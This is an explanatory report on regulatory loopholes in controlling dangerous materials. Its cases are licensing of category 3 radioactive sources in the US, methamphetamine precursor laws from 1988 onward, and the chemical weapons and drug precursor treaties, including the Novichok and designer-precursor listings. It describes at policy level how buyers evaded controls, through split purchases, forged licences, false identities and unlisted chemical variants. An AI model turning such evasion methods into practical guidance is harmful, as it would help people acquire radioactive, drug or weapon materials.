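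In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 40 states that have taken over part of its work license buyers of radioactive sources. Sellers of category 1 and 2 sources must check a buyer's licence with the regulator or through an official verification system, and a national database tracks these sources. Neither the licence check nor the tracking applies to category 3.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested these controls three times with fictitious companies. In 2007 its investigators obtained a genuine licence, altered it and got suppliers to agree to sell them devices that together contained a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then told regulators to visit unknown applicants before licensing them.

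GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes the second test, published in 2016. Three fictitious companies each applied for a licence to hold a source just below the category 2 threshold. Officials visited two of them and refused the licences, but an official in the third case accepted the company's assurances. GAO then got sellers to commit to supplying several category 3 quantities that added up to category 2. The visits had clearly helped, but a single lapse let GAO get around the stricter controls on larger purchases.

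In the third test, the investigators used forged licences instead of applying for a real one. Two American sellers each shipped a category 3 quantity, but the investigators refused both shipments on delivery and they went straight back. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) concluded that a malicious buyer might have accumulated a category 2 quantity in this way. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* added that a third order failed because the licence was recognised as a fake. This may be the same case GAO described, in which a foreign seller checked the licence with a state regulator although no American rule required it. That check exposed the forgery, which supports GAO's recommendation that the NRC make such checks compulsory for category 3 sales.

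The NRC agreed that sellers should verify these licences, but declined to issue an emergency order, saying the likely consequences of a dirty bomb with category 3 material did not justify one. In assessing harm, the NRC considers deaths and injuries from radiation, which would probably be few, while GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation and the cost of cleaning up. In 2019 an accident at the University of Washington with less than a category 3 quantity of caesium-137 cost $156 million. A threshold based on injury to someone handling a source gives little indication of the cost of decontaminating a city district.

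GAO's tests showed that fraud was possible but did not measure how often people attempt it. The real incidents in its 2022 report mostly involve other methods, including 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism since 1990. In one case, a technician in Arizona stole three devices from his workplace, which licence checks would not have prevented. Police arrested him, and according to a court filing, he intended to release the material at a shopping mall.

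### The abandoned verification rule

The NRC had considered tighter control of category 3 sources before. In 2009 its staff recommended adding them to the national tracking database, but the commissioners split two to two. In 2017 the staff advised against both tracking and compulsory verification. The commissioners nevertheless told the staff in December 2021 to prepare a rule on verification, and received a draft a year later.

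The draft would have required a seller to confirm a category 3 buyer's licence through the NRC's verification system or with the authority that issued the licence. On 8 March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision", so they did not approve the draft. The NRC formally dropped the project on 2 April, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

The NRC (2025) replied to GAO again on 13 June 2025. In an enclosure on GAO's priority recommendations, it confirmed that the commissioners had also decided against tracking category 3 sources or adding security rules to stop people accumulating a category 2 quantity. It said that sellers must already establish that a buyer's licence covers the material, and may choose to contact the regulator. It also cited a task force of mainly federal agencies that had found no significant gaps in source security that were not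 already being addressed.

By then the NRC was revising its rules to reduce the burden on industry, as President Trump had ordered in May 2025. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), a proposal published in April, would loosen security for the larger quantities. Companies would no longer have to check every week that their category 2 material was still there. The NRC argues that workers use many of these sources daily and would notice a loss, and that other rules already require companies to detect theft. Security staff would have refresher training every three years instead of every year, unless the security programme changed significantly. The proposal does not include verification of category 3 licences.

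In May the NRC (2026) proposed simpler licences for some low-risk uses, such as portable gauges. A company could register and certify that it understood the requirements instead of applying for an individual licence. An aggregation rule would bar any holder of such a licence from accumulating enough material to reach category 2. This would limit a company's total stock, but it would not reveal a buyer who spread purchases among several companies or used a forged licence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final versions of both the April and May proposals.

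The NRC also proposed in October to raise the amounts of many radioactive materials that people can hold without a licence. The new limits would come from a table designed for determining which containers need warning labels, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026). The NRC considers the table's figures a better guide to risk than the existing limits. The new limits would still be far below category 3 quantities, so the change would not affect the sources GAO bought.

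The NRC has made some progress on a separate recommendation to make licences harder to forge. It plans to test QR codes and digital tokens on them, but has postponed the work and now expects to finish in early 2027, according to GAO's tracking page. GAO recorded no further action on verification as of March 2026. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent to the NRC's chairman that June, repeated a suggestion that Congress consider directing the agency to update its security measures for category 3 material.

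## The medicine exemption for methamphetamine ingredients, 1988 to 2010

GAO's fictitious companies showed that someone could build up a dangerous stock of radioactive material from small purchases. Makers of methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant, have done much the same for decades with medicines from ordinary shops. Small American laboratories usually make the drug from ephedrine, an asthma medicine, or pseudoephedrine, a decongestant. Congress did not want to take these medicines away from patients, so at first it exempted them and regulated only bulk chemicals. Illegal makers bought whatever the law exempted, and Congress then extended the law to cover it.

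### From powder to tablets

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 made sellers keep records of large sales of ephedrine and other listed chemicals, and notify the government of large imports and exports. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) set the threshold for ephedrine at one kilogram. It added up a customer's transactions over a calendar month, so splitting a large order into weekly ones did not avoid the threshold. But the act exempted finished medicines, and methamphetamine makers switched from bulk powder to ephedrine tablets. Prosecutors charged the owners of some of their suppliers.

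In 1993 Congress ended the exemption for medicines with ephedrine as their only active ingredient. Sales below the one-kilogram threshold still required no record, and a kilogram was more than 48,000 tablets of 25 milligrams, according to DEA's *Elimination of Threshold for Ephedrine* (1994). Investigators had found people buying up the stock of one shop after another until they had enough for a batch. Petrol stations and convenience stores sold the tablets in packets of as few as six. The DEA abolished the ephedrine threshold in November 1994, after which the sale of even one packet required a record.

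BDI Pharmaceuticals, which sold the tablets, objected that shops would drop them to avoid ten minutes of paperwork per sale, and that asthma patients would suffer. The DEA replied that each record took about one minute. The Food and Drug Administration supported the change, and the association of state pharmacy boards noted that patients could use other asthma medicines. Companies also proposed lower thresholds, such as 2.5 grams per sale or 6,000 tablets a month. The DEA rejected them all because the laboratories worked in small batches and their suppliers used many shops, so a buyer who reached the limit in one could have gone to the next.

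### The blister-pack exemption

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that producers switched to uncontrolled sources after each federal law. After 1993 those sources were pseudoephedrine and medicines that combined ephedrine with another active ingredient. The Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996 covered both, with a threshold of 24 grams for a single retail sale, or nearly 1,000 pseudoephedrine tablets of 30 milligrams.

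The act also created an exemption for pseudoephedrine in packages of up to 3 grams, with the tablets sealed in blisters of one or two. Shops that sold almost entirely to individuals for personal use could sell these packages without keeping records. Congress presumably expected that few people would open hundreds of blisters to make a drug.

Wholesalers asked for exemptions too. *Implementation of the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996*, a Federal Register rule that took effect in 2002, records the DEA's answers. The DEA refused to exempt distributors who bought less than the wholesale threshold, because anyone could then have obtained almost a kilogram of pseudoephedrine a month without a background check. It also refused to extend the blister-pack exemption to wholesale. It argued that the packs might be too expensive for illegal makers at shop prices but would still be worth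 buying in wholesale quantities. It did cut the registration fee from $595 to $116.

The DEA was more lenient with shops. It dropped a plan to make them keep combination ephedrine medicines behind the counter, although it knew that some of these medicines were reaching laboratories and feared that more would as wholesale controls tightened. In 2000 Congress had lowered the retail threshold to 9 grams but kept the exemption for blister packs. Police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, including dump sites and seized equipment, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013).

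### Limits per buyer

State legislatures acted before Congress. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales of these medicines, most of them by limiting quantities, moving the products out of customers' reach and asking buyers for identification. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, signed in March 2006, introduced similar rules nationwide.

DEA's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) explains the new limits. A shop may sell one person no more than 3.6 grams a day, regardless of the number of transactions. A buyer may not knowingly purchase more than 9 grams in 30 days. Nine grams is 366 pseudoephedrine tablets of 30 milligrams, or about 12 a day. Blister packaging no longer qualifies a product for an exemption, and the act requires it for tablets wherever technically feasible.

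The limits apply to each buyer's combined purchases. Under the 2000 act, someone who bought just under 9 grams every day could have collected almost 270 grams in 30 days without any sale reaching the threshold. The new limit stopped that, but 30 people could still collect 270 grams by buying 9 grams each. Since September 2006 shops have also had to check photo identification and keep a logbook of sales, but a paper logbook shows a shop only the purchases made there.

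The 2005 act also limited how much of these chemicals companies could import or manufacture each year. To set these limits, the DEA needed to know about every shipment, but importers and wholesalers did not have to report pseudoephedrine transactions below one kilogram per customer per month. The DEA's *Removal of Thresholds for the List I Chemicals Pseudoephedrine and Phenylpropanolamine* (2010) estimated that one person could obtain about 11 kilograms a year by staying below this threshold. The rule removed it in August 2010, along with a 2.5-kilogram threshold for phenylpropanolamine, a related chemical.

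The DEA expected removing the thresholds to create little extra work for companies. It believed that nearly all lawful wholesale transactions already exceeded them, and it expected the additional import and export forms to take companies a total of 55 hours a year. Nobody objected to the change. The limits on retail sales stayed in place.

| Rule | Threshold | Exemption or gap | Response | Repair and years taken |
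|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 act | 1 kg of ephedrine per customer per month | Finished medicines | Ephedrine tablets | 1993 act covered the tablets (5 years); DEA abolished the threshold in 1994 (6 years) |
| 1993 act | None for ephedrine from November 1994 | Pseudoephedrine and combination medicines | A switch to these medicines | 1996 act (3 years) |
| 1996 act | 24 g per retail sale | Blister packs of up to 3 g | A switch to exempt medicines | 2000 act lowered the threshold but kept the exemption (4 years) |
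| 2000 act | 9 g per retail sale | Blister packs of up to 3 g | Continued use of exempt medicines | 2005 act, signed in 2006 (6 years) |
| 2005 act, retail | 3.6 g per buyer per day and 9 g per 30 days | No limit on a group's combined purchases | Recruited buyers and false identities | Tracking or prescription laws in some states, from 2006 |
| 2005 act, wholesale | 1 kg of pseudoephedrine per customer per month | Smaller transactions went unreported | DEA warned of possible misuse | DEA abolished the threshold in 2010 (4 years) |

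### Effects on supply and use

In *Impacts of federal ephedrine and pseudoephedrine regulations on methamphetamine-related hospital admissions*, Cunningham and Liu (2003) tracked admissions in California and two other western states. Admissions fell by 35 per cent in California after the 1989 controls on bulk chemicals. In the three states, they fell by between 48 and 71 per cent after a 1995 rule, and by between 38 and 61 per cent after the pseudoephedrine controls of 1997. These falls had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. A fourth rule had no such effect on admissions.

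*Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) compared these results with other measures of drug use. In 1989 emergency departments also recorded about a third fewer cases involving heroin and marijuana, which the chemical controls could not explain. The evidence for an effect in 1995 was better, because the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996. After the 1997 rule, positive tests declined in only one of the five cities with the highest rates.

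Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 government effort against suppliers that cut off much of the ephedrine and pseudoephedrine going to illegal laboratories. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but neither property crime nor violent crime fell substantially. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

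Dobkin and Nicosia found that prices rose in 1995, but the federal price series that Reuter and Caulkins used showed no rise that year. *Precursor to crime*, a later study of the same events, notes that Dobkin and Nicosia relied on Californian data, which may partly explain the difference. The effect of the new rule is also hard to separate from that of the action against suppliers, because both came in the middle of the year. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes a passage in which Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the disruption to the small number of suppliers. If they are right, it would be difficult to repeat once producers were buying from thousands of shops.

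States adopted the later retail restrictions at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues compared each state before and after its law with states that had not yet changed theirs. They estimated that the laws cut the number of laboratories by 36 per cent. Production within the United States fell by about 25 per cent, a smaller drop because the laws mainly affected small laboratories. But the price adjusted for purity did not rise, and they found no change in drug arrests or in positive tests among workers and hospital patients. Their laboratory data end in March 2008, so the 36 per cent estimate excludes most of the later rebound.

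Having fewer laboratories is valuable even if methamphetamine use does not fall, because the laboratories cause fires, burns and contamination. According to GAO, Tennessee removed 1,625 children from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70 million on their foster care. The DEA had spent more than $142 million since 2002 on cleaning up laboratories across the country.

### Groups of buyers and false identities

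Laboratory incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007 and rose to more than 15,000 in 2010. According to GAO, officials attributed the rise mainly to a simpler way of making small batches, which needed less pseudoephedrine, and to "smurfing", in which several people each buy the legal maximum and pool their purchases. Organisers recruited students, homeless people and pensioners, among others, and could resell a $7 box for $30 to $100. Splitting purchases among people in this way is evasion even when every purchase is within the limit, because buying the medicine to make methamphetamine is a crime.

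Some states replaced paper logbooks with an electronic system that links shops and blocks a sale when the buyer has reached the limit. In 2011 the main system, which medicine manufacturers pay for, recorded 15.5 million purchases across 11 states and blocked about 435,000, or roughly one for every 36 that went through. Yet laboratory incidents in Kentucky, which adopted electronic tracking in 2008, rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011, though the increase might have been larger without tracking.

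The system can add up purchases only under the identity a buyer presents. In Tennessee, at least eight people used more than 70 false identity cards to buy 664 grams of pseudoephedrine over nine months, and the system blocked them only once. Automatic blocking also deprived police of evidence. Officers in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that their older systems had let people exceed the limit, and that these excess purchases identified suspects and gave officers grounds for a search warrant.

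Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for these medicines. In Mississippi, laboratory incidents fell by 66 per cent from their peak to about 321 in 2011. GAO concluded that the law had probably helped, but incidents also fell by more than half in some neighbouring states without one. The DEA had no money for clean-ups for much of 2011, which gave police less reason to report laboratories. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a statistical model of what would have happened without the law. They too found fewer small laboratories, but no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

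### Production elsewhere

Methamphetamine from elsewhere probably explains why use changed so little. According to GAO, the DEA estimated that Mexican trafficking organisations produced about 80 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed. Dobkin and colleagues noted that imports from Mexico increased at about the time the states restricted retail sales. An American retail limit affects a laboratory in Mexico only if the laboratory gets its ingredients from American shops. Some ingredients from American shops did reach Mexican organisations, through brokers who bought from smurfing groups and supplied large laboratories in California.

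The Czech Republic had a similar experience after it began tightening controls on pseudoephedrine medicines in 2009. Producers who had bought the medicines from local pharmacies began getting them mainly from neighbouring countries. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, looked for sudden changes in monthly police and hospital figures from 2004 to 2016. They found that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved, and that arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall. The arrest figures are harder to interpret because police made drug markets a higher priority in 2013. A shift towards organised crime is still plausible, since an organised group can import medicines more easily than someone with a kitchen laboratory.

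### The cost to patients and shops

The federal rules inconvenience each customer only slightly, but they apply to a great many people who only have a cold. If a record takes one minute, as the DEA estimated in 1994, the 15.5 million purchases recorded in 11 states in 2011 took about 258,000 hours of shop time. That figure leaves out staff training, the time customers spent waiting, and the burden on people who needed the medicine when the pharmacy counter was closed. Reuter and Caulkins pointed out that these burdens continue while the benefits fade, so a rule can be worthwhile at first but not later. In 2003 nobody had compared the burdens and benefits of the federal rules in this way.

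A prescription requirement places a greater burden on patients. An industry-backed study estimated that a national requirement would reduce the use of pseudoephedrine products by 83 per cent and leave about 60 million people without treatment for colds or allergies, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). Manufacturers had an interest in a high figure. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that sales fell where states required prescriptions, but the limited evidence from Oregon and Mississippi showed no substantial increase in work for doctors and pharmacists. GAO could not determine the overall burden on patients.

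### Combination medicines and pill presses in 2025

Combination medicines, which the 1993 act left exempt, were still causing confusion in 2025. In May that year the DEA updated a notice, *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture*, to remind companies that the controls apply to these medicines too. The notice added no new duties. Wholesalers already had to identify their customers and report suspicious orders, and retailers had to certify that they follow the rules, keep logbooks and respect the sales limits. During the 2010 rule-making, a commenter had argued that combination medicines were of less use to illegal makers. The DEA answered that 760 of 1,343 methamphetamine samples it had analysed from 2005 to 2007 showed signs of these medicines, though it had not chosen the samples at random.

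Canada lost its restrictions on many of these medicines by accident. From 2006, pharmacy regulators listed ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products in national schedules that limited where shops could sell them. In 2024 the regulators removed both ingredients as part of a new policy on natural health products. Many provincial laws referred directly to the schedules, so their restrictions lapsed. The health minister restored controls on natural health products, but not on some ordinary non-prescription medicines.

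New federal rules closed that gap in December 2025, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Precursor Control Regulations (Increased Regulatory Oversight)* (2025). Only pharmacies, hospitals and health practitioners may now sell these products to the public. Pharmacies must keep natural health products with no other medicinal ingredient behind the counter, but may put combination products on open shelves if a pharmacist is available. A package may contain at most 0.4 grams of ephedrine or 3 grams of pseudoephedrine. Unlike the American limits, these apply to each package rather than to a buyer's total purchases.

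Manufacturers objected that there was no evidence that illegal laboratories were using the non-prescription medicines, and others worried about rural patients who live far from a pharmacy. Health Canada answered that it had no indication that shops other than pharmacies were selling the medicines. It estimated that the whole set of changes, which also covered other drug-making chemicals and equipment, would cost about 1 million Canadian dollars over ten years.

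From 2017, importers had to register pill presses brought into Canada, but the law did not mention their parts. Law enforcement agencies reported that criminal groups were taking presses apart before shipping them. Importers must now register a press whether it arrives whole or in pieces, as well as certain parts, such as moulds and dies, that arrive separately. Some critics warned that criminals would respond by 3D printing the parts in Canada.

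## Chemicals outside the control lists, 1985 to 2026

Each time Congress regulated one ingredient of methamphetamine, producers switched to another that was already on sale. A skilled chemist can also make a slightly different substance that has the same effect as a listed one. This form of reclassification works until someone adds the new substance to the list. Governments have faced this problem with chemical weapons and illegal drugs.

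### Supplier controls after Iraq's purchases

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had obtained at least some of the ingredients and materials through ordinary trade, according to the Australia Group, an association of exporting countries formed in response. Several governments began requiring export licences for chemicals that could be used to make such weapons. Their lists differed, so a buyer could look for a country that did not restrict the chemical it wanted, and governments soon noticed attempts to evade the controls. In April 1985 Australia proposed that governments coordinate their controls. Fifteen countries attended the group's first meeting that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*.

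By its own account, the Australia Group wanted controls that would hinder weapons production, be cheap and practical to run, and leave normal trade alone. Licensing suits these aims better than a ban, because many of the chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. By the group's fortieth anniversary, its members were 42 countries and the European Union, according to Australia's foreign minister, Wong, in *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*. Because the members share a common list, buyers have fewer differences between them to exploit. Catch-all controls, such as the European Union's 1995 rule, later covered some exports of unlisted chemicals, but they could not stop a country from making the chemicals itself.

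### A ban on a purpose and a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997 and now has 193 members, also covers unlisted chemicals. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine.

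Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. It bans chemicals according to what they are for, whatever the amount and whether or not they are on a list. A waterworks can lawfully store chlorine that would be a chemical weapon if it were put in a bomb. Quantity still matters as evidence of intent. A laboratory with a few grams of a poison may well be doing research, but one with several tonnes would be expected to explain why it needs that much.

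Inspectors cannot check everyone's intentions, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. These determine what countries must declare and which sites inspectors visit routinely. The annex containing the schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (copy published by the Federation of American Scientists).

Schedule 1 covers known chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, which have few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total and may make them only at a small number of sites. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses. A plant must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it handles more than a set amount in a year, which ranges from one kilogram to one tonne depending on the chemical. It must declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes in a year. Plants that make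 more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals generally have to declare themselves too, so inspectors know something about production outside the lists.

The convention exempts small amounts and weak mixtures. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them. Countries need not declare mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, and Schedule 2 has similar cutoffs, with much lower ones for its most toxic chemicals. A plant can therefore have more than the declarable weight of a chemical without declaring it, if the chemical is in a dilute mixture. The convention's definition of a weapons production facility also leaves out plants with a capacity below one tonne a year. It leaves out plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 per cent of output,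 too, provided that they are subject to declaration and inspection.

These figures suit the danger the negotiators had in mind. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that in the 1980s they mainly wanted to restrain war between states. The purpose-based ban has no minimum amount, so it covers an assassin, who needs very little nerve agent, as well as an army, which needs tonnes.

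### The Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The same chemical fatally poisoned someone in nearby Amesbury at the end of June. The British government identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly begun developing in the 1970s. The government said Russia had very probably either carried out the attack or lost control of its nerve agent. Russia rejected the accusation.

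The agent, a Novichok, was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Writers had described Novichoks for years, and the OPCW's scientific advisers had considered them in 2011, but the published chemical structures contradicted one another and the advisers could not verify any of them. It was still illegal to poison someone with an unlisted agent, or to keep one as a weapon without declaring it. Britain accused Russia of having kept such undeclared weapons for decades.

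The missing entry mattered more for inspection, because a country could make a Novichok in a defence laboratory, supposedly to test gas masks, without declaring the laboratory or admitting inspectors. It could also send a sample abroad without notifying the OPCW. Some related chemicals already fell under a broad entry in Schedule 2, but with lighter duties. The laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW also lacked shared reference data on the new agents, and the scientific advisers recommended adding these data.

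The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Their proposal described two families of chemicals by their general structure. Kelle counts about 300 billion possible chemicals in these families, excluding whole categories of variation. Russia responded with a proposal that listed only seven specific chemicals from the same two families and added three other groups.

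Russia objected that the broad families might include substances of fairly low toxicity. Academic critics thought that both proposals left out agents that should have been covered. Including some harmless chemicals probably did little harm, since hardly anyone had a lawful reason to make any chemical in these families, whereas a list of seven would have encouraged someone to make an eighth that was not listed. Member states adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, after Russia had dropped a group that did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The delegates applauded, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*.

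The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), countries had to report any transfer of the chemicals from that day, and had until 2 October to declare existing sites that planned to keep working with them in 2021. Each newly declared site would then receive an initial inspection. The OPCW also began adding the chemicals to its analytical database, and Kelle infers from this that at least some countries were handling them.

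In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories working for the OPCW found signs of a nerve agent in his blood and urine. The OPCW (2020) reported that the agent resembled chemicals in two of the new entries, but it was not on any schedule, even though the schedules cover billions of substances. Using an unlisted agent gave the poisoner no legal protection, so the choice may have had nothing to do with the schedules.

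The purpose-based ban made the attack on Navalny a breach of the convention, but it did not establish who was responsible. Russia first suggested an OPCW visit, and a team was ready to go, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions. The convention allows members to demand an inspection at short notice, but none had done so when Kelle wrote in 2022. He doubted that an inspection would produce more than circumstantial evidence.

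### Police use of incapacitating chemicals

Whether the convention allows a chemical depends on its intended purpose, so the list of permitted purposes can itself become a loophole. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Tear gas plainly qualifies when police use it on a riot. Countries disagreed for years about whether chemicals that act on the central nervous system also qualify, such as the opioid fentanyl, which can make people drowsy or unconscious.

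On the permissive reading, the word "including" makes riot control just one example of law enforcement. Police could then use a sedating gas to end a hostage crisis if its type and quantity suited the task. On the restrictive reading, no type or quantity could meet that condition, because police who release a drug into the air of a room cannot control how much each person breathes in. Russia used such a chemical to end a siege in a Moscow theatre in 2002. The operation left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement quoted by LatestLY. The department also said it had long worried that some countries were using the exemption to conceal work on weapons.

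On 1 December 2021 the convention's members voted 85 to 10 for a decision initiated by Australia, Switzerland and the United States (Swiss government, *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals*, 2021). The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the text of that decision, treats spraying these chemicals as inconsistent with law enforcement. It relies on the scientific advisers' finding that the margin between an effective dose and a harmful one can be very small in an aerosol. The drug spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police need it to work fast. Doctors can use fentanyl safely because they control the conditions (OPCW, 2021).

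Police may still use tear gas, and the decision does not address other ways of delivering a sedative, so it is narrower than the State Department suggested when it said the vote had effectively ended the exemption. The decision also instructs the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the evidence, since the members based their view on current science.

Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He told TASS that about 10,000 substances act in this way, many of them used in farming and medicine. The decision does not affect those uses, because it concerns only what police spray on people. Police forces do face some uncertainty, since they have no list to consult.

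Shulgin also argued that the OPCW could decide only by consensus, so the vote had no legal or practical meaning (TASS reported both remarks). His claim about consensus is hard to accept, because members had passed the 2020 budget by a two-thirds majority over Russia's opposition. It is less clear whether a majority can settle a treaty's meaning for countries that voted the other way. The ten opponents included Russia, whose conduct had prompted much of the concern, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* observes that they may not feel bound by the decision.

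### Designer precursors

The United Nations drug trafficking convention of 1988 controls precursors, the starting materials for illegal drugs, through two lists, Table I and Table II. Its 191 member countries monitor trade in the listed chemicals, and an importing country can require notice before each shipment. The convention has no close equivalent of the ban on chemical weapons, which also covers unlisted chemicals. Under Article 13, governments are to take the steps they think appropriate against trade in materials and equipment for making illegal drugs, so each government decides how to handle unlisted chemicals.

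Traffickers have responded with designer precursors. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties, defines these in *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) as close chemical relatives of a controlled precursor, made specifically to get around the controls. They usually have no recognised lawful use. Shipping one may be lawful avoidance in a country that has not listed it, although a seller who knows that the buyer makes drugs may be committing a crime.

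The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations body made up of member governments, adds chemicals to the tables by vote, usually on the INCB's advice. The counts below come from a timeline in the INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025).

| Year of decision | Chemicals added | Designer precursors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 1 |
| 2017 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 3 |
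| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 16 |

These 28 additions make up more than half of the 51 chemicals under international control at the end of 2024. Listing chemicals individually left similar ones uncontrolled. In 2019 the Commission listed two members of one family of designer precursors for MDMA (ecstasy), and five years later it had to add seven of their close relatives.

In March 2024 the Commission listed those seven MDMA precursors together with a related family of nine precursors for amphetamine and methamphetamine. This was a step towards family listing, in which one decision covers a group of similar chemicals, including some that traffickers may not have tried yet. But the Commission still named every member, so any relative it had not named stayed outside the listing. China went further and controlled every chemical of the same type in both families and in a third.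 Canada extended its entry for one fentanyl precursor to all derivatives and analogues. The INCB reported seizures of almost 56 tonnes from the amphetamine family, enough to make about 15 tonnes of the finished drugs, and almost 45 tonnes from the MDMA family, enough for about 17 tonnes.

Listing a chemical can work quickly once it takes effect. Two fentanyl precursors joined Table I in December 2024. Before then, the convention did not require exporters to give notice of shipments of either one. In March 2025, the INCB's system of advance notices helped to stop a shipment of three tonnes of one of them, enough to make between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl, according to the United Nations in Ukraine.

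Most of the kinds of chemical that governments report are still outside the tables. In the year to 1 November 2024, governments used an INCB system to tell one another about more than 500 incidents, such as seizures and suspicious shipments. These involved 147 different chemicals, of which 18, or about 12 per cent, were under international control. A customs service that checked only for the listed chemicals would have missed most of the kinds reported. The 12 per cent is a share of the kinds of chemical, not of their weight, and it covers only incidents that governments chose to report.

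### Warnings about unlisted chemicals

Since the 1990s the INCB has kept a surveillance list of chemicals that illicit drug makers use but the convention does not control. The list covers individual substances and groups of common derivatives, and marks those with no recognised lawful use. In 2024 the INCB added sections on ingredients for newer drugs and on substances that dealers mix into them. It also sent governments a separate list of the chemicals covered by the group descriptions, so officials do not have to identify them themselves.

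Only governments can consult the surveillance list, according to INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*. Publishing it would help honest companies spot suspicious orders, but would also show traffickers which substitutes work. Companies have to rely on their national authorities for the information they need.

No one is obliged to act on a warning. Since 2022, governments have been able to use a voluntary version of the notice system to alert one another to shipments of unlisted chemicals, but by late 2024 authorities in only 15 countries were sending such notices. About 50 countries had put at least one unlisted chemical under national control. The system also depends on governments reporting what they find. By November 2024, 115 governments had submitted their annual forms for 2023, but only 33 had described how traffickers obtained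 chemicals or made drugs.

### Speed, certainty and the burden on trade

A purpose-based ban is the fastest of these methods, because it covers a new chemical from the day someone makes it. The Novichok listing took effect almost 20 months after the first formal proposal. The 2024 drug listings took effect more than eight months after the vote, and the INCB had to prepare the case before the vote. Listing a family follows the same procedure as listing one chemical, so it saves time only when the next variant appears. The INCB can update its surveillance list without waiting for governments to vote.

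Approaches that cover new chemicals faster provide less certainty. A company or a customs officer can look up a named chemical, but needs a chemist to tell whether an unfamiliar one belongs to a family. Kelle notes that software could help, but it would still need to be made usable by people without chemical training and accepted by governments. Canada's reference to analogues is even harder to apply, because people can disagree about how similar two substances must be. Under a purpose-based ban, a prosecutor has to prove intent, often from documents and witnesses in a country that will not cooperate. A surveillance list has no legal force, so a government that wants to stop a shipment needs some other power.

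The burden on lawful trade depends mostly on whether a chemical has lawful uses. The INCB knew of no legitimate use or regular trade for any of the 16 designer precursors listed in 2024, so controlling them put almost no burden on businesses. For chemicals like these, the broad Chinese approach seems better than naming each one. A researcher who needs a small sample can apply for permission.

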